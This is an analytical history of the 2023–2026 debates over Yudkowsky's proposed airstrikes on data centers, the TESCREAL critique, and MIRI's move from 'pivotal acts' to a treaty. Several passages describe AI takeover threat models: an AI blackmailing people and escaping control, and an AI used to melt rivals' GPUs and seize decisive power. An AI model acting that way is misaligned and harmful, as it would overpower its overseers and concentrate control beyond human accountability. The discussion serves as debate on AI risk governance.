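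The resemblance disappears when expected deaths are compared. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, while Germany has more than 80 million inhabitants, so the president could justify the attack only by counting people who do not exist yet. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote in TIME that extinction was the most likely outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction was 90%, that a worldwide halt would remove it, and that enforcing the halt carried a 20% risk of a nuclear war that would kill five billion people. Expected deaths would fall from 7.2 billion to 1 billion, counting only people now alive.

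For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, however, going ahead with AI would cause 80 million expected deaths and the halt would still cause a billion, so the halt looks reckless unless future generations also count. Torres's warning therefore applies best to longtermists with moderate forecasts, who would have to count future generations to justify risking war. It applies much less to Yudkowsky, whose forecast alone leads to his conclusion.

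Torres also described Yudkowsky as a TESCREAList alongside Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who for a while used the word in his own Twitter profile. Andreessen is an accelerationist, someone who wants faster AI development and opposes most limits on it. Yudkowsky is a leading "doomer", an often hostile label for people who think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. In Torres's account, the two men share a vision of the future but disagree about how likely disaster is. If so, the vision alone cannot explain the proposal to bomb data centers, because Andreessen has the same vision but rejects the proposal.

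### The workshop notes and the Wuhan answer

Torres also cited the minutes of an invitation-only workshop on AI safety, which someone had sent to Torres. The workshop was held in Berkeley in late 2022 with initial money from the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body. Participants had listed violence against AI companies and researchers among possible strategies, at least once indicating that they were joking. MIRI was not directly involved, though one of the organizers later worked there and Yudkowsky reportedly went to an afterparty.

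Torres admitted that it was unclear how serious the participants were, and nothing in the article suggests that any of them acted on the remarks. The objections in the minutes are still troubling. As Torres reports them, participants noted that violence could harm AI governance and that doing without AGI would mean losing a lot of good things, but not that murder is wrong. They may have thought so anyway, since minutes seldom record what everybody takes for granted. But Torres was worried about how "lone wolves" might take such talk, and that worry looked less far-fetched after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

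Yudkowsky gave an answer on social media that is harder to dismiss as a careless joke. Asked whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan laboratory that was studying pathogens in 2019, he put the chance that the lab had killed a few million people at about 50%. He said that if he could bomb it secretly, he probably would, "and then throw up a lot", but that if people were going to see it, the act would not be worth the damage to his credibility on AGI.

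The question assumed hindsight, and Yudkowsky treated it as a time-machine puzzle. Still, a secret bombing by one man is the opposite of the lawful force his treaty called for. Yudkowsky had conceded in his first addendum to the TIME article that unlawful force is not always wrong, and he now described a case in which he would probably use it. His answer supports Torres's claim that Yudkowsky sets no firm limit on means better than the TIME article does, because the article proposed a treaty.

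### Subtracting 40,000 from 8,054,000,000

The best-known evidence Torres cites is a reply that Yudkowsky wrote three days after the TIME article. Someone asked him on social media, "How many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI?" He answered that there should be enough survivors "in close contact to form a viable reproductive population, with room to spare", and that they should have a sustainable food supply. As long as that was true, there was "still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

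In Truthdig, Torres used Yudkowsky's answer to calculate a death toll. Estimates of a viable population run from about 150 to 40,000 people, and Torres used the higher figure. Subtracting it from the world population at the time, about 8,054,000,000, leaves 8,053,960,000. Torres concluded that Yudkowsky would "allow" more than eight billion people to die for the sake of reaching the stars.

The subtraction is correct. It ignores Yudkowsky's phrase about "room to spare", but this makes little difference to the total. Even if he had wanted 40 million survivors, a thousand times as many, the number of deaths would be 8,014,000,000.

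Torres's conclusion does not follow from Yudkowsky's answer. Yudkowsky was asked about deaths *to prevent AGI*, which he expected to kill everyone, including those eight billion. He was comparing a world with a few survivors to a world with none, and almost anyone would prefer the first. Torres instead assumed that the eight billion would otherwise live and that Yudkowsky would give them up for space travel. Yudkowsky's answer about the smallest population that could recover does not imply that any number of deaths is acceptable as long as that many people survive, still less that those deaths would be justified if AGI could be stopped with fewer.

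But Yudkowsky's answer is open to criticism, because he accepted the word "allowed" without protest and gave no odds. The odds matter a great deal if his answer is read as the number of deaths he would accept to prevent extinction. Counting only people now alive, accepting the certain death of all but 40,000 makes sense only if the chance that everyone would otherwise die is above 99.9995%. A forum commenter had described Yudkowsky as more than 99% sure, which is not enough. Anyone who accepted those deaths at lower odds would have to care about something besides the people now living, such as the survival of humanity or what it might become. His remark about the stars suggests that he does.

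The reply therefore supports Torres's account of what Yudkowsky values, but not the claim that he would sacrifice eight billion people. He did not propose such a sacrifice either. The treaty he proposed in TIME carried some risk of nuclear war, whereas the question on social media assumed the deaths.

Torres responded to Yudkowsky's denial that he wanted a nuclear first strike by asking what difference it makes if the result is a nuclear war that kills more than eight billion people. But earlier in the same article, Torres had written that all-out nuclear war probably would not kill everyone on Earth. A war that killed more than eight billion would leave fewer than 54 million people alive, and Torres offered no evidence that a strike on a data center would lead to such a war.

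### Critics of the airstrike, not of pivotal acts

None of this evidence concerns a pivotal act. Torres does not mention the term or the melting of GPUs in the two Truthdig articles of 2023 or the 2025 review of Yudkowsky's book. Torres objects there to the airstrike, the risk of nuclear war and the reply about survivors. The abstract of Torres's paper with Gebru does not discuss pivotal acts either.

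Torres described the airstrike proposal more accurately than many reporters. In the article about the workshop, Torres wrote that countries would sign a treaty authorizing military strikes, and noted that Yudkowsky wanted only conventional ones. Torres's explanation of the acronym was less precise because it mentioned military strikes on data centers but not the treaty.

Pivotal acts would have suited Torres's argument much better, since a small team that uses its AI to disable everyone else's computers is accountable to nobody. *AGI Ruin*, with its remark about settling for an AGI that might kill more than a billion people, had been public since 2022, so it is surprising that a hostile critic who knew the field so well did not use it. One likely reason is that Torres left the movement in 2019, and the term spread widely only after MIRI published the conversations with Ngo in late 2021.

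### Brennan's reply

Ozy Brennan gave the fullest answer to Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in June 2024 in Asterisk, a magazine close to the effective altruism movement. Brennan granted that the acronym was useful to confused outsiders, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything in AI policy but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in liberal democracy would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

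Brennan complained that Torres treated everyone who held one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres has since answered that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare are not TESCREALists. That narrows the charge but still does not exempt people who fear AI and have no interest in the other beliefs.

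On the charge of extremism itself, Brennan made several points:

- **Thought experiments.** Analytic philosophers routinely argue about repugnant cases, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire. Brennan thought Torres had found little evidence that anyone in these movements carried such arguments through to their conclusions.
- **Tiny probabilities.** Philosophers in the movement generally treat it as a paradox when a minute chance of saving the future seems to justify killing people now, and they look for ways out. People who work on AI risk expect dangerous AI this century. They do not reason from a one-in-a-billion chance.
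- **Nuclear risk.** Almost anything that one nuclear power does to another affects the risk of war. NATO did not abandon Ukraine for that reason, and Brennan held that Yudkowsky's reasoning was "no different" from what policymakers had done since 1945.
- **Threats.** Torres had received threatening messages and counted them as evidence that the movement was dangerous. Brennan condemned the threats but pointed out that if one person in ten thousand sends them, critics of any large group will get some.

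The argument about tiny probabilities is the strongest of these, because it shows how Yudkowsky differs from the president in Häggström's example. The argument about nuclear risk is overstated. NATO governments sent weapons to Ukraine but were careful not to attack Russia themselves, while the TIME article recommended bombing a site inside a country that might have nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky himself called a threat of that kind "extraordinary".

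Brennan also made concessions, despite the essay's confident tone. Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual, Brennan wrote, because they act on some of their philosophical conclusions, "and there, of course, comes the danger." They use the phrase "getting off the crazy train" for refusing to follow an argument once it leads somewhere monstrous. Brennan gave a good reason to get off before genocide, which is that a person who thinks a genocide is justified is far more likely to be mistaken than right. But Brennan admitted that it is difficult to find a principled place to stop. Torres's question about what is off the table is therefore only half answered, because Brennan ruled out mass murder but offered no rule for less extreme cases, such as a secret bombing that might prevent a pandemic.

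Brennan also did not discuss the reply about survivors, Torres's subtraction, the workshop notes or the Wuhan answer. Brennan asserted that Torres had not shown TESCREALists doing "anything extreme" and listed harmless activities, such as fundraising and advising people on how to talk to journalists. On Bankman-Fried, Brennan argued that evil people turn up in every large movement and that effective altruists had universally condemned his fraud. One effective altruist objected that Bankman-Fried had been a respected and influential figure, and probably would not have committed the fraud if the movement had not existed. Others answered that he behaved like any other fraudster and that his last investments made no sense even by his own philosophy.

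*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on the quarrel between researchers in AI ethics and those in alignment, lists the TESCREAL acronym among the ethics side's accusations that alignment researchers lack integrity. It reports that some critics think these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of the whole field. This form of the TESCREAL argument has a different weakness, which is that an idea's origin does not show whether it is true. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, it would do so whatever the first people to say so believed about eugenics. Torres's extremism argument is better because it is about what believers may do.

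### The 2025 review

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. Torres reviewed it for Truthdig that October in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Torres repeated the charge that the authors would risk billions of deaths in a nuclear war, but the main accusation was new: that the book was "propaganda" for the TESCREAL ideologies and its authors had deliberately left out their real goal.

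Torres's best evidence is a footnote in a 2024 MIRI report, which says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and that MIRI wants humanity to build them once people know how to do so safely. In the book, by contrast, the authors tell readers that "Humanity could still decide not to build it." Someone who supports a ban and thinks it should be permanent would want to know that its leading advocates see it as temporary. MIRI did not fully hide this view, however, since it published the footnote itself. Torres also wrote that the authors want superintelligence "as quickly as possible", which conflicts with the footnote's condition that people first know how to build it safely.

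The review also depends on a distinction between "terminal extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* dies out whether or not anything succeeds it, and "final extinction", in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres argued that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, and that ordinary readers therefore misunderstand their warnings of human extinction.

Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not worried about being replaced by a better organism, only that the organism "won't be better". In another conversation, he said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to bring about godlike beings who cared about one another and had fun, he would "ultimately make that trade-off". He insisted that people do not actually face this choice. The statement still goes further than the 2023 reply about survivors, because it accepts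 an outcome with no survivors.

Other passages support Torres less well. Yudkowsky said that people might be sentimental enough to move everyone off the Earth and keep it as "a park". Torres took this as a callous wish to be rid of humanity, but the remark reads more naturally as a guess that people who have moved elsewhere might preserve the planet out of affection. Yudkowsky also saw the case for letting a living person choose eternal youth without any brain upgrades. But he doubted whether having ordinary human children would be ethical once transhuman children were possible, and compared the choice to deliberately having a severely disabled child. If everyone came to agree with him, the human species would end without any killing. Torres is entitled to object to that future, and disabled people have particular reason to.

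Torres's recommendation is closer to the book's than the tone of the review suggests. Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, though Torres does not think anyone is close to building one. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is possible in principle, but Torres thinks no one could keep a constantly changing, self-improving system under control for long. Torres borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who likens a permanent guarantee of safety to a perpetual motion machine. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, as the activist group Stop AI does.

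Brennan had already asked how Torres would enforce the moratorium on AI research they supported, and had seen no way to do it without some threat of military force. The question is even harder to answer for a permanent ban. Yudkowsky's halt could end once researchers learned to align a superintelligence, but Torres's would have to hold against every government, company and hidden laboratory for as long as anyone could build one. Torres also thinks that superintelligence would end in annihilation no matter who built it, which leaves even less room to tolerate a violation. In the review, Torres does not argue that there is plenty of time or that trade sanctions would be enough to back a ban, and does not discuss what should happen if a nuclear-armed state refuses to comply. Until Torres addresses this, the airstrike is a poor basis for distinguishing their position from Yudkowsky's.

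### The 2026 newsletter

By 2026 Torres was writing mainly in a newsletter, Realtime Techpocalypse, and emphasizing the movement's goals over the methods it would use to reach them. Torres now also uses TESCREAL more broadly, as a name for the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. This makes the term less useful as evidence of extremism, because most people in Silicon Valley do not want to bomb data centers.

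Torres argued in *AI Safety, Explained* (September 2026) that the traditional aims of AI safety research are "broadly pro-extinctionist". Torres takes Bostrom's term "existential catastrophe" to mean any event that prevents a posthuman utopia. On this reading, alignment means making sure that a superintelligence causes no such catastrophe, so an aligned superintelligence is one that brings about the utopia. Torres expects biological humans to die out in that utopia.

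The argument depends heavily on how existential risk is defined. Brennan gives the usual definition, a risk of human extinction or of a greatly curtailed future. An AI that left everyone alive and did nothing about space would avoid the first of these, and many people who work on AI safety would be very happy with it. Torres partly allowed for this by limiting the claim to the field "as traditionally conceived". The argument works better as a question to put to Yudkowsky and Bostrom than as a description of everyone who uses the word "alignment".

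On November 2, Torres (2026) turned to journalists in *The Media Is Failing Us*, which set out seven questions that anyone covering the race to superintelligence should be able to answer, beginning with the meaning of TESCREAL. Torres complained that newspapers kept giving space to people from the movement and told readers about the danger of a misaligned AI without mentioning what a successful one was supposed to bring. The request is reasonable, and most reporters did the opposite in 2023, when they quoted the airstrike proposal and ignored the beliefs behind it.

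Writers who have little in common with Torres have also used the acronym to criticize the movement's goals. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, published in Crisis Magazine, the Catholic writer Eric Sammons (2026) presented TESCREAL as a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism". *Whose Safety?* (2026), an academic paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, repeats Gebru and Torres's point that the movement swings between utopia and apocalypse. It adds that fear of the apocalypse has made members want to build superintelligence first, rather than stopping them from building it.

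In October, Torres (2026) reported in *Humor and Dread* talking with about fifteen academics and activists about founding an anti-TESCREAL institute. Torres had also essentially finished a book on the movement, but Bloomsbury could not publish it until spring 2028. After the midterm elections, in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) saw a New York Times profile of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as a sign that the press was catching up, because it covered his early interest in the Singularity and his ties to effective altruism. Torres hoped the institute could now influence young progressives entering the House and Senate.

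## Investors, lobbyists and lawmakers in the fight over regulation, 2023–2024

Torres took the airstrike proposal as a warning about the people who want to build AGI, while Marc Andreessen, whom Torres places in the same movement as Yudkowsky, took it as a warning about those who want to restrict AI. In June 2023 Andreessen published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World" on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

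In his essay on a16z, his firm's site, Andreessen wrote that believers in killer AI wanted extreme restrictions, ranging from a ban on developing AI to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He did not name Yudkowsky or mention a treaty. The mention of airstrikes is a bare but recognizable account of the TIME article. The mention of nuclear war is wrong, since Yudkowsky had asked states to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, not to seek one. Later in the essay, Andreessen listed "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" among the events that the movement expects to save the world. More than two months earlier, Yudkowsky had explicitly denied wanting nuclear first strikes.

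### Baptists, bootleggers and a cult

Andreessen borrowed his main argument about motives from economics. Prohibition in the United States had two kinds of supporters: Baptists, who sincerely thought alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers, who made money selling it illegally. In the AI debate, as SiliconANGLE (2023) summarized him, the Baptists are those who spread the panic and the bootleggers are those who take advantage of it. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the 2010 banking reform, which reformers had wanted to use to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks were much larger by 2023. He expected AI rules to shelter a few big companies from competition in the same way.

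This is a reasonable worry about licensing, which Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged on Congress. It does not fit the TIME article, because Yudkowsky wanted to close every large GPU cluster, including OpenAI's, and no AI company would profit from that. Andreessen also stretched "bootlegger" to cover anyone who receives a salary or grant to warn about AI. By that standard his own optimism is suspect too, since his firm invests in AI companies. In 2025 the firm helped fund Leading the Future, a network of political committees. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* places the network at the forefront of the industry's campaign against AI laws.

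Andreessen conceded that attacking motives was not enough, and he gave two arguments against the forecast of extinction. The first was that AI is mathematics and code, which people own and control, so it can no more come alive and want to kill someone than a toaster can. But a system doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal, as chess programs show. The second was that the forecast is unscientific because nobody says what would falsify it. It is fair to ask this of Yudkowsky, who rests much of his case on what a system stronger than any yet built would do, but Andreessen did not say what would falsify his own confidence either.

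He then called the movement an apocalypse cult. He inserted AI into an encyclopedia definition of millenarianism, the belief that a sudden transformation of society is coming and that a devout few will bring it about or survive it. He also recalled California's history of cults, including the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family, and warned that such groups find it hard to avoid crossing the line into violence. Torres used the same word that summer, quoting in Truthdig a prominent member of the San Francisco scene who thought it had become a "full grown apocalypse cult".

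Andreessen and Torres therefore agreed that the believers were dangerous but disagreed about nearly everything that should follow. Torres wanted a moratorium on AI research, while Andreessen wanted the United States to "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can". Their agreement does little to support either position. If a group behaves like a cult, that is a reason to worry about what its members might do, as Solana had in April, but it does not show whether a superintelligence would be safe.

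### The accelerationists

Andreessen followed the essay in October with the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a broader attack on the idea that society should slow technology down. Fortune (2023) put him "clearly in the anti-Frankenstein camp". By then a loose online movement with similar views was forming under the name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. One of its main proponents posted as "Beff Jezos".

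Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explained the appeal of accelerationism well. He said the AI safety movement told developers to just stop, while the accelerationists told them they were already heroes. Andreessen's June essay ended by calling AI engineers heroes, "every one". A proposal to bomb their data centers made the contrast easy to draw.

The accelerationists' more serious argument was about power. Andreessen wrote that AI is as easy to come by as air, so only a world government that controlled every computer could ban it. He imagined "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters seizing rogue GPUs" and thought that no society worth protecting would survive this. He was answering people who would ban AI to keep it from criminals and terrorists, and nothing in the passage suggests that he had heard of pivotal acts. But the scene closely resembles the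 GPU-melting example, in which an AI uses tiny machines to destroy GPUs.

His own plan is in tension with this fear. He thought the greatest risk of AI was that China would come to dominate it globally, and he wanted the West to achieve superiority first. He did want AI to spread widely within Western societies, which would leave any one group there with less power. But people elsewhere might see less difference between an American team that melts their chips and an American lead that nobody can overcome.

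### Would a pivotal act be a takeover?

The blogger Vivek Haldar, another critic of the "doomers", shared Andreessen's concern about power. In *AI doomers will doom us*, he argued that any body able to stop dangerous AI would have to monitor things like large draws of electricity, and would soon find other technologies to forbid. He called such a body a politburo outside democratic and judicial control. He also complained that individual liberty never came up in Yudkowsky's many podcast interviews, and that no host had asked about it.

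Haldar was objecting to a ban on AI, but Buterin wrote about pivotal acts by name, which few well-known critics from outside the alignment field did. In late November 2023 he published a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) presented as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. He was not a complete outsider, since he thanked Nate Soares of MIRI, among others, for comments on the draft. He took the risk of extinction seriously but saw "far too many plans to save the world" that involved giving a small group extreme and opaque power and hoping for the best. He had an example in OpenAI's board, which had just fired Altman and then failed to explain why.

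Buterin classed pivotal acts with proposals for a single international AGI project. He thought both tended toward a minimal world government run with AI. In 2024 he explained the theory more fully to Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization close to effective altruism. As he described it, people build a superintelligent AI to do one thing, such as "burn every chip farm to give us a couple more decades", and then it stops and disappears. Such an AI might be easier to build and to agree on than one that governs permanently.

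Buterin's version is generous. An AI that disappeared after burning the chips would meet Yudkowsky's standard only if it also left the world with defenses good enough to last. Buterin's version included those defenses, but creating them is the harder part of the job.

Buterin objected that nobody trusts any one group enough to let it control advanced AI. He had run nine polls on three platforms, asking whether people would prefer a single group to have a monopoly on advanced AI or the whole world to wait ten years for it. The group was a company, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven. Buterin admitted that the samples were small. People who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls also probably distrust central authority more than most, so the result is better evidence about the technology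 world than about the public.

The interview with Wiblin contains the reasons that make this a strong objection:

- **AI removes the old limits on tyranny.** A dictator used to need many people to watch and punish everyone else. Buterin, who was born in Russia, described how the authorities there let a protest happen, identify those present from camera footage and arrest them weeks later. With enough AI, a regime might never lose its grip.
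- **Nobody chooses who takes over.** People who imagine a world authority tend to picture their own government in charge. Buterin suggested picturing a major government chosen at random, which could be the American, the Russian or the Chinese one.
- **Fear of domination makes countries race.** A plan that other states see as a bid for world control will also frighten governments that have no interest in libertarian ideas.

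Yudkowsky had already conceded a related point on LessWrong, writing that machines able to melt every GPU could also melt other things. Whoever carries out a pivotal act could therefore choose to rule, and everyone else could rely only on that group's promise not to.

Wiblin replied that nobody he knew had wanted to centralize power, and that many people had come to the idea reluctantly because a world with many competing superintelligences looked unstable. Buterin partly agreed, because one AI's lead over another could widen. If two AIs both double in capability every year and one starts out twice as capable as the other, it stays twice as capable. But if the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, because better AIs are better at improving AI, the leader will be three times as capable as its rival by the time it has doubled, and six times as capable by the time it has grown fivefold.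 A single discovery that multiplied one side's computing power could widen the gap even faster. Somebody may then end up in control whether or not anyone planned a pivotal act.

The strength of the objection depends mostly on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at about 10% in 2023 and at 8% or 9% in 2024. At those odds, a permanent dictatorship could easily be the larger danger, and a plan that made one more likely would not be worth the risk. Yudkowsky expects extinction unless someone acts, so for him even an untrustworthy group that could carry out a pivotal act might be better than none.

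Buterin also asked whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI, perhaps with an exception for biomedical research, might be more popular than licensing schemes that left the technology to a few. That is close to what Yudkowsky had proposed in TIME, and it suggests that distrust of monopolies counts more heavily against a pivotal act than against an international halt. A halt would still need inspectors, but in the interview Buterin suggested exempting AI that runs on ordinary consumer hardware, which would remove much of the need to search people's homes. However, Yudkowsky's proposed cap on computing power would fall as algorithms improved, and it could eventually reach those machines.

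Buterin proposed speeding up technologies that favor defense, such as better vaccines and more secure software. He called this d/acc, with the "d" standing for "defensive" or "decentralized", among other things. It resembles Critch's pivotal process, in which many people and institutions end the danger together. Buterin accepted that most of this work would come too late if superintelligence arrived within five years. Wiblin thought the essay might be the only text that both Andreessen and a popular social media account warning of extinction had ever shared approvingly.

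### Think tanks and the money in Washington

Professional opponents of regulation made a more practical case. In June 2023, Adam Thierer wrote *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He cited the TIME article for the claim that governments should consider airstrikes on data centers, "potentially even with nuclear weapons", repeating Andreessen's mistake in a document meant for policymakers. He also called Yudkowsky a "prominent AI ethicist", a label that neither Yudkowsky nor most AI ethicists would like.

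Thierer argued that bans and pauses are futile because no major power will give up AI while its adversaries pursue it, and that trying to impose them could create hostility between states or block technologies that reduce other risks. He preferred constant communication between governments, with informal norms and professional standards. His futility argument is good, but it weakens the case for alarm about airstrikes. If no great power will ever join the treaty, there will be no coalition to carry out strikes. Strikes become a real danger only if several governments come to believe in the threat, and those governments would also have a reason to accept limits on themselves.

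Politico's October 2023 article on who was paying for AI policy work in Washington does not discuss Yudkowsky, airstrikes or pivotal acts, though the airstrike line might have been expected there. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a fellow from the program working on AI or biosecurity.

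Most of the critics Politico quoted came from AI ethics. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Andreessen made the same argument about bootleggers, but these critics wanted more regulation of existing AI. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden big companies and spare small ones. He also denied that money motivated the organization or its grantees.

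The most likely reason the coverage leaves out airstrikes is that the people in it were asking for something much milder. In April 2023, within weeks of the TIME article, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation was circulating a licensing plan that he said he had shared with about forty congressional staff members. Licensing would let approved companies continue, whereas Yudkowsky wanted all of them to stop. Later coverage also focused on money and influence. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, skeptical researchers complained that hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists were skewing how policymakers talked about AI safety.

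### Lawmakers who engaged

Representative Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, interviewed Yudkowsky on his podcast, Hold These Truths, on July 13, 2023. According to the show's summary, Yudkowsky argued that AI is an existential threat and described how it might escape control, from programs that blackmail people to self-replicating nanorobots. In the GPU-melting example, such machines are instead the means of rescue. Crenshaw and Yudkowsky also discussed how to build global coalitions to rein in AI, how China sees the technology, and what Congress could do first to limit the harm while "still enabling its promising advances". The summary does not mention airstrikes or pivotal acts.

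In Truthdig, Torres cited Crenshaw's interview with Yudkowsky as a sign that Yudkowsky's extremism was entering politics. The interview does show that an elected official thought Yudkowsky worth a long conversation less than four months after the TIME article. But Crenshaw's wish to keep AI research going suggests that he did not come away wanting a halt. In a later episode of the podcast, *Hold These Truths with Dan Crenshaw*, he and Paul Scharre discussed the AI arms race with China. Scharre had led the group that wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and he favored licensing advanced AI.

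Senators of both parties took the danger seriously but did not adopt Yudkowsky's remedy. That September, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, heard Alstott and others testify about existential risk and spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, proposed a framework that would require companies to have licenses to work on advanced AI.

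The campaign against such rules continued into 2024. In May, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) set out in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* to document the most recent "extreme rhetoric" about AI, and called 2023 and 2024 banner years for panics about it. California's legislature was then considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut those models down. Andreessen's firm opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out the largest models even when they weren't used for anything risky.

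## How the field's vocabulary and public messages changed, 2022–2025

By the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, MIRI had dropped the term "pivotal act" from its main public statements and was asking for an international halt instead. The order of events suggests that the change had causes other than the hostile commentary on the TIME article over the preceding eighteen months.

MIRI set out its new position in stages. In early January 2024, MIRI (2024) said in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy on May 29. *The Problem*, MIRI's essay for newcomers, appeared on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. In September, Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI posted *A Draft of a Treaty,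 with Annotations* on the book's website.

| Date | Text | "Pivotal act"? | Goal | Wording on force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | *AGI Ruin* | Yes | One team uses its AI to stop all the others | "Burn all GPUs" |
| June 2022 | Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* | Yes, as a target of criticism | Many institutions end the danger together | Devices that disable hardware running a rogue AI |
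| March 2023 | The TIME article | No | Indefinite worldwide moratorium | Airstrikes, and "some risk of nuclear exchange" |
| January 2024 | MIRI, strategy update | No | Agreement to halt, or at least an "off switch" | An agreement "with actual teeth" |
| May 2024 | MIRI, communications strategy | No | "Shut it down", or at least an "off switch" | None |
| February 2025 | MIRI, *The Problem* | No | Halt, worldwide ban, "off switch" | None |
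| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Reviewers mention none | Ban by treaty, with monitoring of AI chips | Cyberattacks, sabotage and bombing |
| September 2025 | MIRI, draft treaty | Not among its defined terms | Ban by treaty, with an international agency | "Protective Actions" as a last resort |

### What came too early to be a reaction

The term "pivotal act" was already missing from Yudkowsky's TIME article, so the response to that article cannot explain why the term disappeared. The response would also have given MIRI little reason to drop it, because most of the reporters and lobbyists who objected to bombing data centers had never heard of pivotal acts. Buterin attacked pivotal acts by name, but not until November 2023, eight months after the article.

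The edit that limited "pivotal act" to good outcomes was made in November 2021, and Critch's two essays against the idea appeared in April and June 2022. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but in it Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable", as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

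The term's absence from Yudkowsky's March 2023 TIME article does not prove that he had given up the idea. TIME's readers did not know the phrase, and he would have needed several paragraphs to explain it. MIRI had also mostly addressed people who might do alignment research until then, and it now wanted to reach policymakers and the public, so some of the change in vocabulary only put the same ideas into more familiar words. But outsiders can adopt jargon when they find it useful. In 2023, Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum on AI, which MIRI's chief executive attended, by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

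### Why MIRI stopped planning on an AI that saves the world

MIRI gave its own explanation in the January update. It wrote that until recently it had placed much more hope in an "AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation" than in a treaty. Using an aligned AI to keep everyone else from building a dangerous one is a pivotal act under another name. MIRI had preferred this approach, despite slow technical progress, because an enforced international agreement was so obviously difficult. It changed its mind because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because its efforts to reach the public had gone better than expected.

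The loss of hope began before 2022. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and late in 2021 Yudkowsky described the situation as "incredibly grim". That pessimism alone did not end the talk of pivotal acts. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky considered a successful one very unlikely but still treated it as necessary for survival, because he expected even less from agreements among developers.

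A treaty began to look like the better option to MIRI when the public responded to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and then to MIRI itself. MIRI wrote that it was pleasantly surprised by the reception of Yudkowsky's February 2023 interview on the podcast Bankless and of the TIME article, which was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The reaction to the TIME article therefore encouraged MIRI.

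Page views are poor evidence of agreement, since people also click on things that appall them. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies how to communicate about AI risk, offered somewhat better evidence. Its representative commented under the update that the group had measured the article's effectiveness and found the numbers "actually pretty good".

The term "pivotal act" still appeared in the same discussion. A commenter defending MIRI's priorities wrote that if AI were easy to use for concrete tasks such as building nanotechnology, the priority would instead be to "use AI to prevent anyone else from destroying the world with AI", and called this a pivotal act. The commenter wanted a treaty because they thought people were very unlikely to be able to control the first superintelligences, so nobody would have an obedient AI to carry out a pivotal act.

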